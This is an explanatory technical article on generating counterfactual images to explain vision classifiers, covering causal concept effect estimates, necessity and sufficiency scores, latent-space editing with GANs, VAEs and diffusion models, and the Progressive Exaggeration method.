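# Generative counterfactual images for explaining vision classifiers

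## What a counterfactual image is and what it can show

A counterfactual image is an edited version of an input image, made to show what change would alter an image classifier's output. For example, a classifier might label photographs of faces "smiling" or "not smiling". From a photograph labeled "smiling", a second program produces a copy in which the same person, against the same background, has flatter and paler cheeks. The classifier labels the copy "not smiling", so the differences between the two pictures were enough to change its decision.

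In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) edited faces from CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, to flip the output of a smile classifier. From looking at the edits, they suspected that the classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks, so they tested this on people in front of a camera. The classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones "smiling" when the person was not, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These tests used individual faces, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

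The target classifier is the model whose decisions are under study, and the generator is the model that produces the edited picture. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. With two classes, a single logit $s$ is enough, and the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, the usual threshold for switching the label. The measured size of an edit's effect depends on whether it is expressed in logits or probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 2.4 to the logit, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.3, even though the second step barely changes the probability.

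### The search for a nearby image

The standard recipe comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could use without understanding the model. Their example is an applicant on £30,000 a year whom the lender would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a statement automatically, they solve

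$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f$ the classifier and $y'$ the desired output. The first term is large when the output is far from $y'$. The second term, $d$, measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In practice the search starts with some $\lambda$, finds the best $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the classifier's weights fixed.

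The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function $d$. Wachter and colleagues tried the formula on a small dataset of law students, with a network that predicted first-year grades from race, prior grade-point average and entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, the search proposed changing one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing each variable's change by that variable's spread in the data brought the grade-point averages back into a sensible range. As a first choice, they recommend summing the absolute changes, each divided by the variable's typical deviation from its median, because this tends to change only a few variables.

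Images do not allow such an easy repair. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, and nearly every possible list looks like static. The realistic images form a thin region called the data manifold. A grade average of −1.6 can be ruled out on its own, but whether a picture is realistic depends on how its pixels fit together. If the search can change each pixel freely, it can reach the target output by changing thousands of them very slightly. The result is usually an adversarial example, an input changed, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. It satisfies the formula, but a viewer learns nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem and warned that it is at least as important for the solution to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original.

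*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, writes the missing condition as an extra penalty $l(x';X)$, which grows as the candidate leaves the manifold of the training data $X$. It illustrates this with a short route across a decision boundary that ends among unrealistic inputs and a longer one that stays where the data lie. The penalty steers the search toward the longer route. With images, it is more common to build the condition into the search itself by adjusting the internal code from which a generator produces an image. Every candidate is then at least an image the generator can produce. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) points out that this protection is partial, because the search can still reach codes unlike any the generator was given in training.

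Three requirements follow, and people who build these methods score them separately:

- **Validity** is whether the edit changes the target classifier's output as intended. The share of edits that do is the flip rate.
- **Minimality** is how little the edited image differs from the original, counted in pixels or in concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as eyeglasses or hair colour.
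- **Realism** is how closely the edited image resembles real images of the same kind.

Realism affects what a counterfactual image can show. Jeanneret and colleagues explain that if an edit introduces an unnatural artefact, nobody can tell whether the decision flipped because of the added object or because the picture no longer resembled anything in the training data. Realism can also conflict with keeping the change small. The smallest valid change tends to be unrealistic, and a very realistic generator may redraw more of the picture than necessary.

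### Two different questions

The investigator fixes the desired output, and the search finds a change to the picture that would flip the classifier's decision to that output.

The other question is how much a chosen concept affects the classifier's output. The investigator changes the concept in many images, trying to keep everything else the same, and records the average change in output. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a classifier that detects smiling, testing whether its prediction would change if the person's hair had been longer. The measure is the edited face's score minus the original face's score, averaged over many generated faces. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines the corresponding quantity as the expected output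 with the concept present minus the expected output with it absent. The paper calls this a global explanation because it covers a whole class of images, whereas a local explanation covers a single image.

If the smallest edit that flips a decision leaves a person's skin tone unchanged, the classifier may still use skin tone, because some other change may simply have been smaller. Wachter and colleagues make this point about race in tabular data. They note that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depends on it, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence either way. Averaging a concept's effect over many faces can hide a dependence too. The concept can raise the score for some faces and lower it for others, so the mean may be near zero even though the concept decides individual cases.

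### How the generators work

Both questions need a model that produces realistic images and that someone can steer.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a pair of networks. In Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the encoder maps an image to a range of likely codes, each a short list of numbers, and the decoder maps a code back to an image. Training rewards accurate copies and penalises the encoder when its codes stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a plain autoencoder can leave its codes in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, while the penalty means a VAE tends to fill the space of codes, called the latent space. A *conditional* VAE gives the decoder a label alongside the code. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep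 Generative Models* (2014). The label specified the digit, so the code captured the handwriting style. If the label changes from 3 to 8 and the code stays the same, the decoder draws an 8 in the same handwriting. Goyal and colleagues apply this method to concepts by decoding one code with two values of a concept and comparing the classifier's outputs.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains two networks against each other, together called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than chance. GANs can produce sharp images, but the basic design has no encoder to turn an image into a code. Editing a particular photograph therefore requires first finding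 a code that reproduces it, and the copy may be imperfect. The difference between an image and the generator's copy of it, before any edit, is the reconstruction error.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a GAN that gives better control over the image. An eight-layer network translates a random code of 512 numbers into a second code of the same length, which sets the "style" at every layer of the image-making network, from a 4-by-4 grid up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. Styles at the coarsest layers govern pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Those at the middle layers govern smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and those at the finest layers govern mostly the colour scheme. The translation step helps with editing because the second code does not have to match the mix of features in the training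 data, as the random codes do. If long-haired men are missing from the photographs, the space of random codes is warped to leave them out, and a straight step towards longer hair may also change the sex of the face. Single features lie closer to straight lines in the space of second codes.

Diffusion models start from noise. In the forward process, a program mixes an image with random noise until nothing of the image is left. The noisy version at step $t$ is

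$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. A network learns to undo the process one step at a time. Run from pure noise, it draws a new image. Run from a photograph with only a little noise added, it returns something close to that photograph, with fine detail redrawn to look natural, and this is what makes it useful for editing. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, diffusion models trailed GANs in quality until Ho and colleagues published their version in 2020. They now underlie the leading image generators, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes.

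Methods for making counterfactual images have adopted each of these generators in turn, and they are still changing. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to carry samples along smooth paths from one distribution to another. It has so far been applied only to MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) searches the latent space of large pretrained models instead of training a generator for each dataset.

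### What an edit adds to a heatmap

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affected the output. In the smile example, a heatmap might highlight the cheeks without showing whether their height, their colour or the crease beside the mouth was responsible. An edited image that only reddens the cheeks shows whether their colour affects the output for that face.

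A heatmap also tends not to show why a classifier chose one class rather than another. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bird that a classifier labels a crested auklet. A heatmap may highlight its crown, slender neck and coloured beak. But red-faced cormorants share many of those features, so much of the heatmap doesn't help explain why the classifier did not choose "red-faced cormorant". The paper's method singles out the beak.

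The method swaps patches between two photographs, without a generator. The classifier's inner layers describe each photograph as a grid of cells. To change the label from "auklet" to "cormorant", the program tries replacing each cell of the auklet's grid with each cell of the cormorant's and keeps the swap that most raises the probability of "cormorant". It repeats this until the label flips. Because the swap changes the classifier's internal features rather than the pixels, the output for natural photographs is a pair of matching boxes, not a finished picture. The highlighted patches were also used to teach people to tell bird species apart. The method can only propose changes that use what the second photograph contains, but it has lasted, partly because it needs no extra training. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a common strategy among non-generative methods,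 and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) names it as the method closest to its own.

Infilling came slightly earlier. Older methods tested whether a region matters by covering it with grey, blur or random noise and measuring the change in the classifier's score. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) objected that the score may drop only because a face with a grey square on it is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. They instead used a generative model to fill the region with content that fits the surroundings, and searched for the smallest region that had to stay visible to preserve the classifier's prediction. On 1,971 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, filling with a strong GAN left the least of the heatmap outside the hand-drawn box around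 the object. The method still produces a heatmap, but later work kept its principle that a test image should look like a real one.

### The edit describes the classifier

A counterfactual image shows how a classifier behaves, which may not reflect how the world works. Wachter and colleagues state that their explanations describe beliefs, which need not match reality. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Without that star sign the trust would go, but that doesn't establish whether Capricorns are trustworthy. Similarly, making the cheeks paler can change a classifier's output from "smiling" to "not smiling" while the smile stays the same. An edit that changes the output for a scan from "diseased" to "healthy" shows what the classifier responds to, and a doctor would be wrong to read it as a picture of recovery.

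*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) treats the images' dependence on the classifier as a defect, since the images inherit the classifier's biases. Its method leaves out the classifier, comparing healthy scans with patients' scans and swapping only the features that distinguish the two groups. This is a reasonable way to study a disease, but the results describe the data rather than a classifier. The inherited biases are what someone needs to see when checking whether a classifier uses a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to use.

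The generator complicates even the narrower claim, because patterns it learned from its own training images can end up in the picture. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* lists three possible origins for what a viewer sees: the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's learned version of a normal image, and accidents of the search. Denton and colleagues encountered the second. When they added heavy make-up to generated faces, the hair often changed style or colour too, because the two are correlated in celebrity photographs. If the smiling score then changes, either the make-up or the hair may be responsible.

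## Measuring how much a named concept changes the output

Suppose a classifier detects bicycles, and street photographs that show a bicycle usually also show a car. To measure how much cars affect the output, one could take the average bicycle score over photographs with cars and subtract the average over photographs without them. Goyal and colleagues use this example to explain why the difference is misleading and why they replace it with the causal concept effect (CaCE).

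In their example, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, but the bicycle classifier doesn't rely on cars, so editing them out of the bicycle photographs barely changes its score. In a hypothetical dataset where half of the photographs contain a car and half contain a bicycle, a correlation of 0.8 means that bicycles appear in 90% of the photographs with cars and 10% of those without. A perfect bicycle detector then averages 0.9 on the photographs with cars and 0.1 on the rest. Subtracting these averages gives 0.8 even though cars have no effect on the score, because photographs with cars are more likely to contain bicycles, a problem statisticians call confounding.

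### The definition

CaCE compares images that differ only in the concept:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\bigr].$$

Here $I$ is an image, $f(I)$ is the classifier's output, and $C$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many images. The notation $do(C=1)$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the concept to "present" instead of selecting images that already have it. Without the two $do$ operators, the formula becomes the ordinary comparison of photographs, $\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=0]$. The formula with the $do$ operators is the average treatment effect from medical trials, with the concept in place of a drug.

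The subscript $g$ stands for the process that turns concepts into images, and the effect depends on that process. For example, a classifier may respond differently to a cut-out car pasted identically onto every photograph than to a car actually parked in the street, with its shadow and reflections. The definition also assumes that one concept can be changed without changing any others. This assumption fails when concepts exclude each other, as baldness and blonde hair do.

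*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) argues that changing one factor should also change the factors it affects, rather than leaving the rest of the picture fixed. Making a person older, for example, would usually also make their hair greyer. The method needs a graph of which factors cause which. A program sets one factor, draws new values for every factor downstream of it, fetches or generates the matching image, and averages the classifier's outputs. The method was tested on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. This dataset contains every combination of its factors, so the program could look images up without a generator. For one image that the classifier got wrong, changing the floor colour was the only single-factor change that would have corrected the answer.

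The two definitions suit different purposes. Holding everything else fixed shows whether a classifier responds to grey hair itself. Finding out how it would classify the same person at seventy also requires changing the other features that change with age.

### Two estimates from one generator

Outside artificial datasets, nobody can add or remove a concept perfectly. Goyal and colleagues approximate the change with a conditional VAE trained on the classifier's training data. The VAE receives a class label and a concept label with each image.

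Their first estimate, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random latent code and choose a class label.
2. Decode the code with the concept label set to 1, then decode the same code with the label set to 0.
3. Run the target classifier on both images and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Repeat with many random codes and average the differences.

Dec-CaCE is calculated without real images, so it cannot explain the classifier's behaviour on particular images, such as those it misclassifies. The second estimate, EncDec-CaCE, can do this because it starts from real images. The encoder takes an image with its two labels and gives a range of codes that fit it. The program samples one of these codes, flips the concept label, decodes, and compares the classifier's output for the new image with its output for the original. Averaging the differences over a set of images gives the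 estimate for that set.

In one example, a classifier that labels faces "man" or "woman" was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore eyeglasses. It gave one face with eyeglasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman". For the generated copy without eyeglasses, the probability was 0.40, so the effect for that face was 0.48. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training photographs wore eyeglasses, removing them from another face only changed the probability from 0.94 to 0.92.

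Newer editors have made the editing step easier to set up, but researchers still measure a concept's effect by subtracting one classifier score from another. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent writes editing instructions in plain language, an image-editing model carries them out, and the agent compares the classifier's scores before and after the edit.

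### Comparing the estimates with a known effect

To check the estimates, Goyal and colleagues needed images whose concepts they could change exactly. Their simplest dataset, BARS, contains pictures of a single bar. The classifier decides whether the bar is horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. A program draws the pictures, so the researchers could redraw each one in the other colour and measure the true effect. They made several versions of the dataset, with colour and direction correlated to different degrees, and trained a small network on each.

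They compared their estimates with the plain subtraction and with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV uses example images of a concept to find the direction in the classifier's internal activations that points towards them, then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defines the TCAV score as the fraction of the class's images for which this step would raise the score.

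The table gives results for BARS and for two datasets of photographs. The second column shows how often the concept appears in each of the two classes.

| Dataset and concept | Share in each class | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Plain subtraction | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| BARS, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
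| BARS, red | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.00 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| CelebA, blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| CelebA, blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.00 |
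| CelebA, blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |

When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, the classifier used colour, and recolouring a bar changed its output by 0.58 on average. Dec-CaCE estimated this change to within 0.01, EncDec-CaCE estimated about half of it, and both the plain subtraction and TCAV gave 1.00. With the 60/40 split, the classifier did not use colour at all, but the plain subtraction still gave 0.21.

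The plain subtraction gives 0.21 because it measures the correlation between colour and orientation in the dataset. If the dataset has equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so a flawless classifier that never used colour would score 0.20. In the 99/1 dataset the same classifier would score 0.98, almost the same as the 1.00 measured for a classifier that relies heavily on colour.

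The TCAV column is not on the same scale as the others. A score of 1.00 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for every image tested, even if only slightly. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV counts only the sign of each change because the sizes have no fixed scale. A meaningless concept should score about 0.5, which the original paper's significance test uses as its baseline. It is therefore fair to criticise TCAV's score of 0.76 for indicating a consistent influence from a colour that the classifier ignores, but not to read it as an overestimate of 0.76.

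Goyal and colleagues repeated the test with photographs, using a dataset called COCO-Miniplaces. A program pastes the same object, at the same size and in the same place, onto pictures of rooms, and the classifier has to tell "bathroom" from "shower". The researchers chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the classifiers learned to ignore the object, so its effect was zero. Dec-CaCE's estimates were again close, within about 0.06 of the true effect in every version of the dataset. This is good evidence that the method can work on photographs, although a generator can learn a fixed cut-out much more easily than a concept such as age.

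No exact answer exists for CelebA, where the classifier labels faces as male or female and the concept is blonde hair. The reference values come from StarGAN, a GAN that translates a photograph into a version with different attributes. EncDec-CaCE matches them almost perfectly, but Goyal and colleagues computed them by the same procedure, comparing each real photograph with a generated edit, which makes the match weaker evidence of accuracy. If StarGAN changes hair colour too little, or alters the face along with the hair, the reference values are wrong. Dec-CaCE gives higher values (0.585 against 0.523 in the 99/1 dataset), and the experiment doesn't show which number is closer to the true effect.

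### Why the estimate from real images can fall short

Goyal and colleagues note that Dec-CaCE did better than EncDec-CaCE on BARS, but they do not explain why. Other work suggests a likely reason, though applying it here is an inference. Training leads the encoder to keep whatever helps the decoder copy the image, including the colour of a red bar. If the code still contains the colour, the decoder can draw a bar that is still red, or only partly green, despite the flipped label, and the classifier's output then changes too little.

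Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) measured this failure on faces in *Adversarial Information Factorization*. They combined a conditional VAE with a GAN and tried to remove smiles by flipping the label. According to a separate classifier, this worked in only 22% of cases. They then added a network trained to predict the label from the code, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. This removed information about the smile from the code, and flipping the label then worked in 98% of cases.

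This does not yet explain why Dec-CaCE, which uses the same decoder, avoids the problem. Two later papers describe the same contrast in other generators. In *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021), switching the class had little effect on an encoded image but worked well when the generator drew from random codes. The paper attributes this to training for exact copies, which squeezes the codes of real images into tiny regions where the output is almost fixed. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, also found that a generator can ignore a changed label for an encoded image even when it follows labels in random sampling. To address this, they train the generator further so that a second set of networks can predict the new attribute from the edited image.

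This explanation does not fit every result. In a fourth dataset, colored-MNIST, each handwritten digit has a typical colour, and EncDec-CaCE did not underestimate the effect there. When the link between colour and digit was strongest, it gave 0.099, against a true effect of 0.094. The shortfall could also come from a flip that works in only one direction. If the VAE could turn red bars green but not green bars red, and half the bars were red, the average would also be about half the true effect. Goyal and colleagues report averages over both directions, so their numbers do not distinguish the two explanations.

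Another weakness of EncDec-CaCE is that it compares a real image with a generated one, so the measured difference includes reconstruction error. Dec-CaCE compares two generated images, so flaws common to both can cancel out.

### Tests for when the true effect is unknown

Someone auditing a real classifier doesn't know a concept's true effect, so they can't compare their estimate with it. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the generator, and they ran both on colored-MNIST.

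The positive test uses the class label itself as the concept. Turning a 3 into an 8 should change a good digit classifier's output a great deal, so a small measured effect points to a weak generator. With ten classes, they average the absolute change over all ten probabilities. If the classifier moves all its confidence from one digit to another, two of the ten probabilities change by 1 and the average is 0.2, which is the maximum. They measured 0.152. (The paper labels this number a ground-truth value, although the procedure it describes uses generated images.)

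In the null test, each image has a 50% chance of receiving a dummy concept unrelated to the digit. The measured effect should be close to zero, and it was 0.003.

Goyal and colleagues warn that an estimate can pass both tests and still be wrong, though failing them suggests that it is badly wrong. A faulty generator could easily pass both. One might redraw the digit correctly but ignore the colour label. It would pass the positive test, which changes only the digit, and the null test, because ignoring a label produces no effect. The estimated effect of colour would then be zero for every classifier. Another generator might alter the hair whenever it adds make-up, as Denton and colleagues' did. The null test would miss this entanglement because the dummy concept is not correlated with anything else. A better check would use a concept whose effect is known and which is about as subtle, and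 as correlated with other concepts, as the one under study. BARS and COCO-Miniplaces provide such concepts, but only for bars and pasted objects.

The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the quality of the generator. On colored-MNIST, a VAE with a convolutional encoder, the kind of network usually used for images, gave estimates 8 to 49% closer to the truth than one with a simpler encoder.

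### Counting the decisions that flip

An average effect of 0.05 could come from a slight change in every image or from a large change in a few. Necessity and sufficiency scores instead measure how often an edit changes the decision. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) developed these scores for tabular data in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* and illustrated them with loan applications. For one refused applicant, the sufficiency score for the loan's purpose was 28%, the probability that the algorithm would have approved the loan if its purpose had been furniture. For an approved applicant, the necessity score for credit history was 53%, the probability that a worse history would have led to a refusal.

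Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, apply the same scores to images. Write $A$ for the concept and $Y$ for the classifier's decision, with 1 for present or favourable and 0 for absent or unfavourable. Then

$$\mathrm{NEC}=P\bigl(Y_{A\leftarrow 0}=0\mid A=1,\,Y=1\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{SUF}=P\bigl(Y_{A\leftarrow 1}=1\mid A=0,\,Y=0\bigr).$$

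The subscript $A\leftarrow 0$ means "after an edit that removes the concept". Necessity is the share of favourable decisions, among images with the concept, that removing it would overturn. Sufficiency is the share of unfavourable decisions, among images without the concept, that adding it would overturn.

Effects in opposite directions cancel out in an average but still show up in these scores. Suppose a classifier labels 50 faces "attractive" and 50 "not attractive", and none of the people wear eyeglasses. Adding eyeglasses changes the labels of ten faces in each group. The average change in the label is zero, but the sufficiency score is 10 out of 50, or 0.2. The scores also lose information, because they count only changes that cross the classification threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.45 does not count, but a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 does.

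To make the edits, Alipour and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 model that others had trained. They added a small network called a shift predictor, which takes a face's latent code and a list of desired attributes and returns a new code. Training penalises the shift predictor when an attribute classifier finds attributes in the new face that don't match the desired ones, and also for the distance between the old and new codes. They then edited 200 randomly generated faces to explain a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. Adding heavy make-up or making a face look younger most often changed its label to "attractive", while adding baldness or a moustache most often removed that label.

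As a check, Alipour and colleagues replaced the classifier with a logistic regression, a weighted sum whose weights can be read directly, and found that the scores broadly agreed with the weights. This was an easy test, because the regression received a short list of attribute values instead of images. The results for the image classifier are less certain. They assumed that the six attributes they studied were independent, but their edits often changed several at once, and they acknowledge that the method does not separate the attributes' effects. The high score for heavy make-up may be partly due to something else that changed with it.

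In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) use StarGAN to edit CelebA faces and give sufficiency scores for a classifier that labels the faces "young" or "old". Grey hair was enough to change the label from "young" to "old" for 31.8% of the faces, and eyeglasses for 0.2%. The figure for grey hair was 58.0% among men and 18.1% among women, a difference the overall score does not show.

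The same paper compares sufficiency with TCAV for a classifier of attractiveness. For women labelled "not attractive", arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, the highest of any concept tested. Drawing arched eyebrows flipped only 3.4% of the decisions for the young women with that label. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picks up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. The gap may also arise partly because the two scores count different things. A concept can raise every face's classifier score slightly without pushing many faces over the threshold.

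They also tried letting an edit change the other features it would affect, as Parafita and Vitrià recommend. Adding make-up alone flipped 35.3% of the "not attractive" decisions for young women who wore none. The figure rose to 41.0% when a causal model also let the make-up change how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows looked. This result depends on the causal model, and a language model set the direction of many of its arrows.

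Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that StarGAN drew grey hair comparatively badly, presumably because the training photographs contain few examples, and that the poor quality may have contributed to the flips behind the grey-hair scores. Parafita and Vitrià had described the general problem using the example of a woman with a moustache. Because GAN training penalises images that look unlike the training data, a generator may fail to draw the moustache, or may make the face less feminine to accommodate it. The first failure would hide a classifier's sensitivity to moustaches, and the second would attribute to the moustache an effect caused by changes in the rest of the face.

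## Moving an image through the latent space of a GAN or autoencoder

Flipping a concept label gives one picture before the edit and one after it. A generator can also draw the pictures in between, because a small change to a latent code usually makes a small change to the image. Running the target classifier on the whole series shows where its output changes and what the picture looks like at that point. The procedure has five steps:

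1. Encode the photograph $x$ as a latent code $z_0$, or search for a suitable code if the generator is a GAN.
2. Choose a direction $d$ in the latent space.
3. Move along it in steps of size $\eta$, so that the code after $k$ steps is $z_k = z_0 + k\eta d$.
4. Decode each code into an image $g(z_k)$, where $g$ is the generator.
5. Run the target classifier on each image and record the output.

The values in the following table are invented. The classifier gives the probability that a face is "old", and moving along the direction makes the person's hair greyer.

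| Image | Probability of "old" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Generator's copy, no edit | 0.27 | −0.99 |
| Step 1 | 0.31 | −0.80 |
| Step 2 | 0.36 | −0.58 |
| Step 3 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Step 4 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Step 5 | 0.79 | 1.32 |

Before any edit, the copy scores 0.07 higher than the photograph because of reconstruction error, so the right baseline for the edit is the copy's score of 0.27. The label flips between steps 2 and 3. The logit rises by about 0.2 at each of the first two steps, by about 0.9 at each of the next two, and by 0.1 at the last, so the pictures at steps 3 and 4 are the most important to inspect. If the hair turns visibly grey there and nothing else changes, hair colour is the likely cause. If wrinkles appear at the same point, the curve cannot separate their effect from that of hair colour. The small rise at the last step could mean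 either that the classifier has stopped responding to greyer hair or that the generator has stopped making the hair greyer.

### Where the direction comes from

One way to find a direction for a concept such as eyeglasses is to fit a linear separator to labelled codes. A program decodes many random codes, labels each picture as having eyeglasses or not, and fits a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between the two groups of codes. Moving a code at right angles to this boundary adds or removes eyeglasses. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) reports such boundaries for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. All five classified over 95% of codes correctly when the face had a clear-cut attribute score, and over 75% across 480,000 random faces. According to the longer version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), the attribute reverses just as the code crosses the boundary.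 A straight line is therefore a fair approximation for these concepts, but moving along it also changes whatever else distinguishes the two groups, such as age if most of the people with eyeglasses are old.

A separator fitted to concept labels answers the question of how much a named concept matters. To find out what would flip the decision, the program can follow the classifier's own gradient. It calculates how the output depends on each pixel and how each pixel depends on the code, then moves the code in the direction that most raises the target class:

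$$z^{(i+1)} = z^{(i)} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial (f\circ g)_t}{\partial z}\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Here $(f \circ g)_t$ is the classifier's output for target class $t$ on the decoded image, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The program recalculates the direction at every step, so the path can bend. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*. It has no penalty for straying from the original image. To stay close, it relies on starting there and stopping once the classifier is confident enough. They compared it with an earlier method that adds such a penalty. The penalty kept the edited faces closer to the originals, but it lengthened the search, and a separately trained classifier agreed less often that the edited faces belonged to the target class.

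The remaining approach trains the generator to take the desired classifier output as an input and produce a matching image, so no search is needed after training.

### Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known generator of this kind. A user supplies an image $x$ and a requested change $\delta$ in the classifier's probability $f(x)$. The resulting image, $x_\delta$, should look real, produce a probability of about $f(x)+\delta$, and still show the same subject.

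The method divides the classifier's output range, from 0 to 1, into equal bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1. An encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a code, and the generator $G$ uses that code and the number $c$ of the requested bin to produce the counterfactual image $x_\delta = G(E(x), c)$. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the other networks train on a loss with four terms.

**The adversarial loss** makes the generated images realistic. The discriminator receives each real image paired with the bin the classifier assigns it to, and each generated image paired with the requested bin. To pass as real, a generated image must therefore also look typical of the requested bin.

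**The KL term** ties the achieved output to the requested one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With two classes, a requested probability $p$ and an achieved probability $q$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the request is 0.8, the penalty is zero when the classifier returns 0.8, 0.19 when it returns 0.5, and 0.83 when it returns 0.2.

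**The reconstruction term** applies when the requested bin is the photograph's own, so the image should not change. It sums the absolute pixel differences between the photograph and the generator's picture.

**The cycle term** requires edits to be reversible. The program encodes the edited image, generates a new image with the original bin as the target, and compares the result with the original photograph. A generator that replaced the person or the background while adding a smile would have trouble restoring the original.

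Singla and colleagues gave the last two terms a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1. After training, requesting each bin in turn produces a series of images, such as one face going from a straight mouth to a broad grin. The classifier's outputs for these images matched the requests almost perfectly for a young/old classifier and less closely for a smiling classifier.

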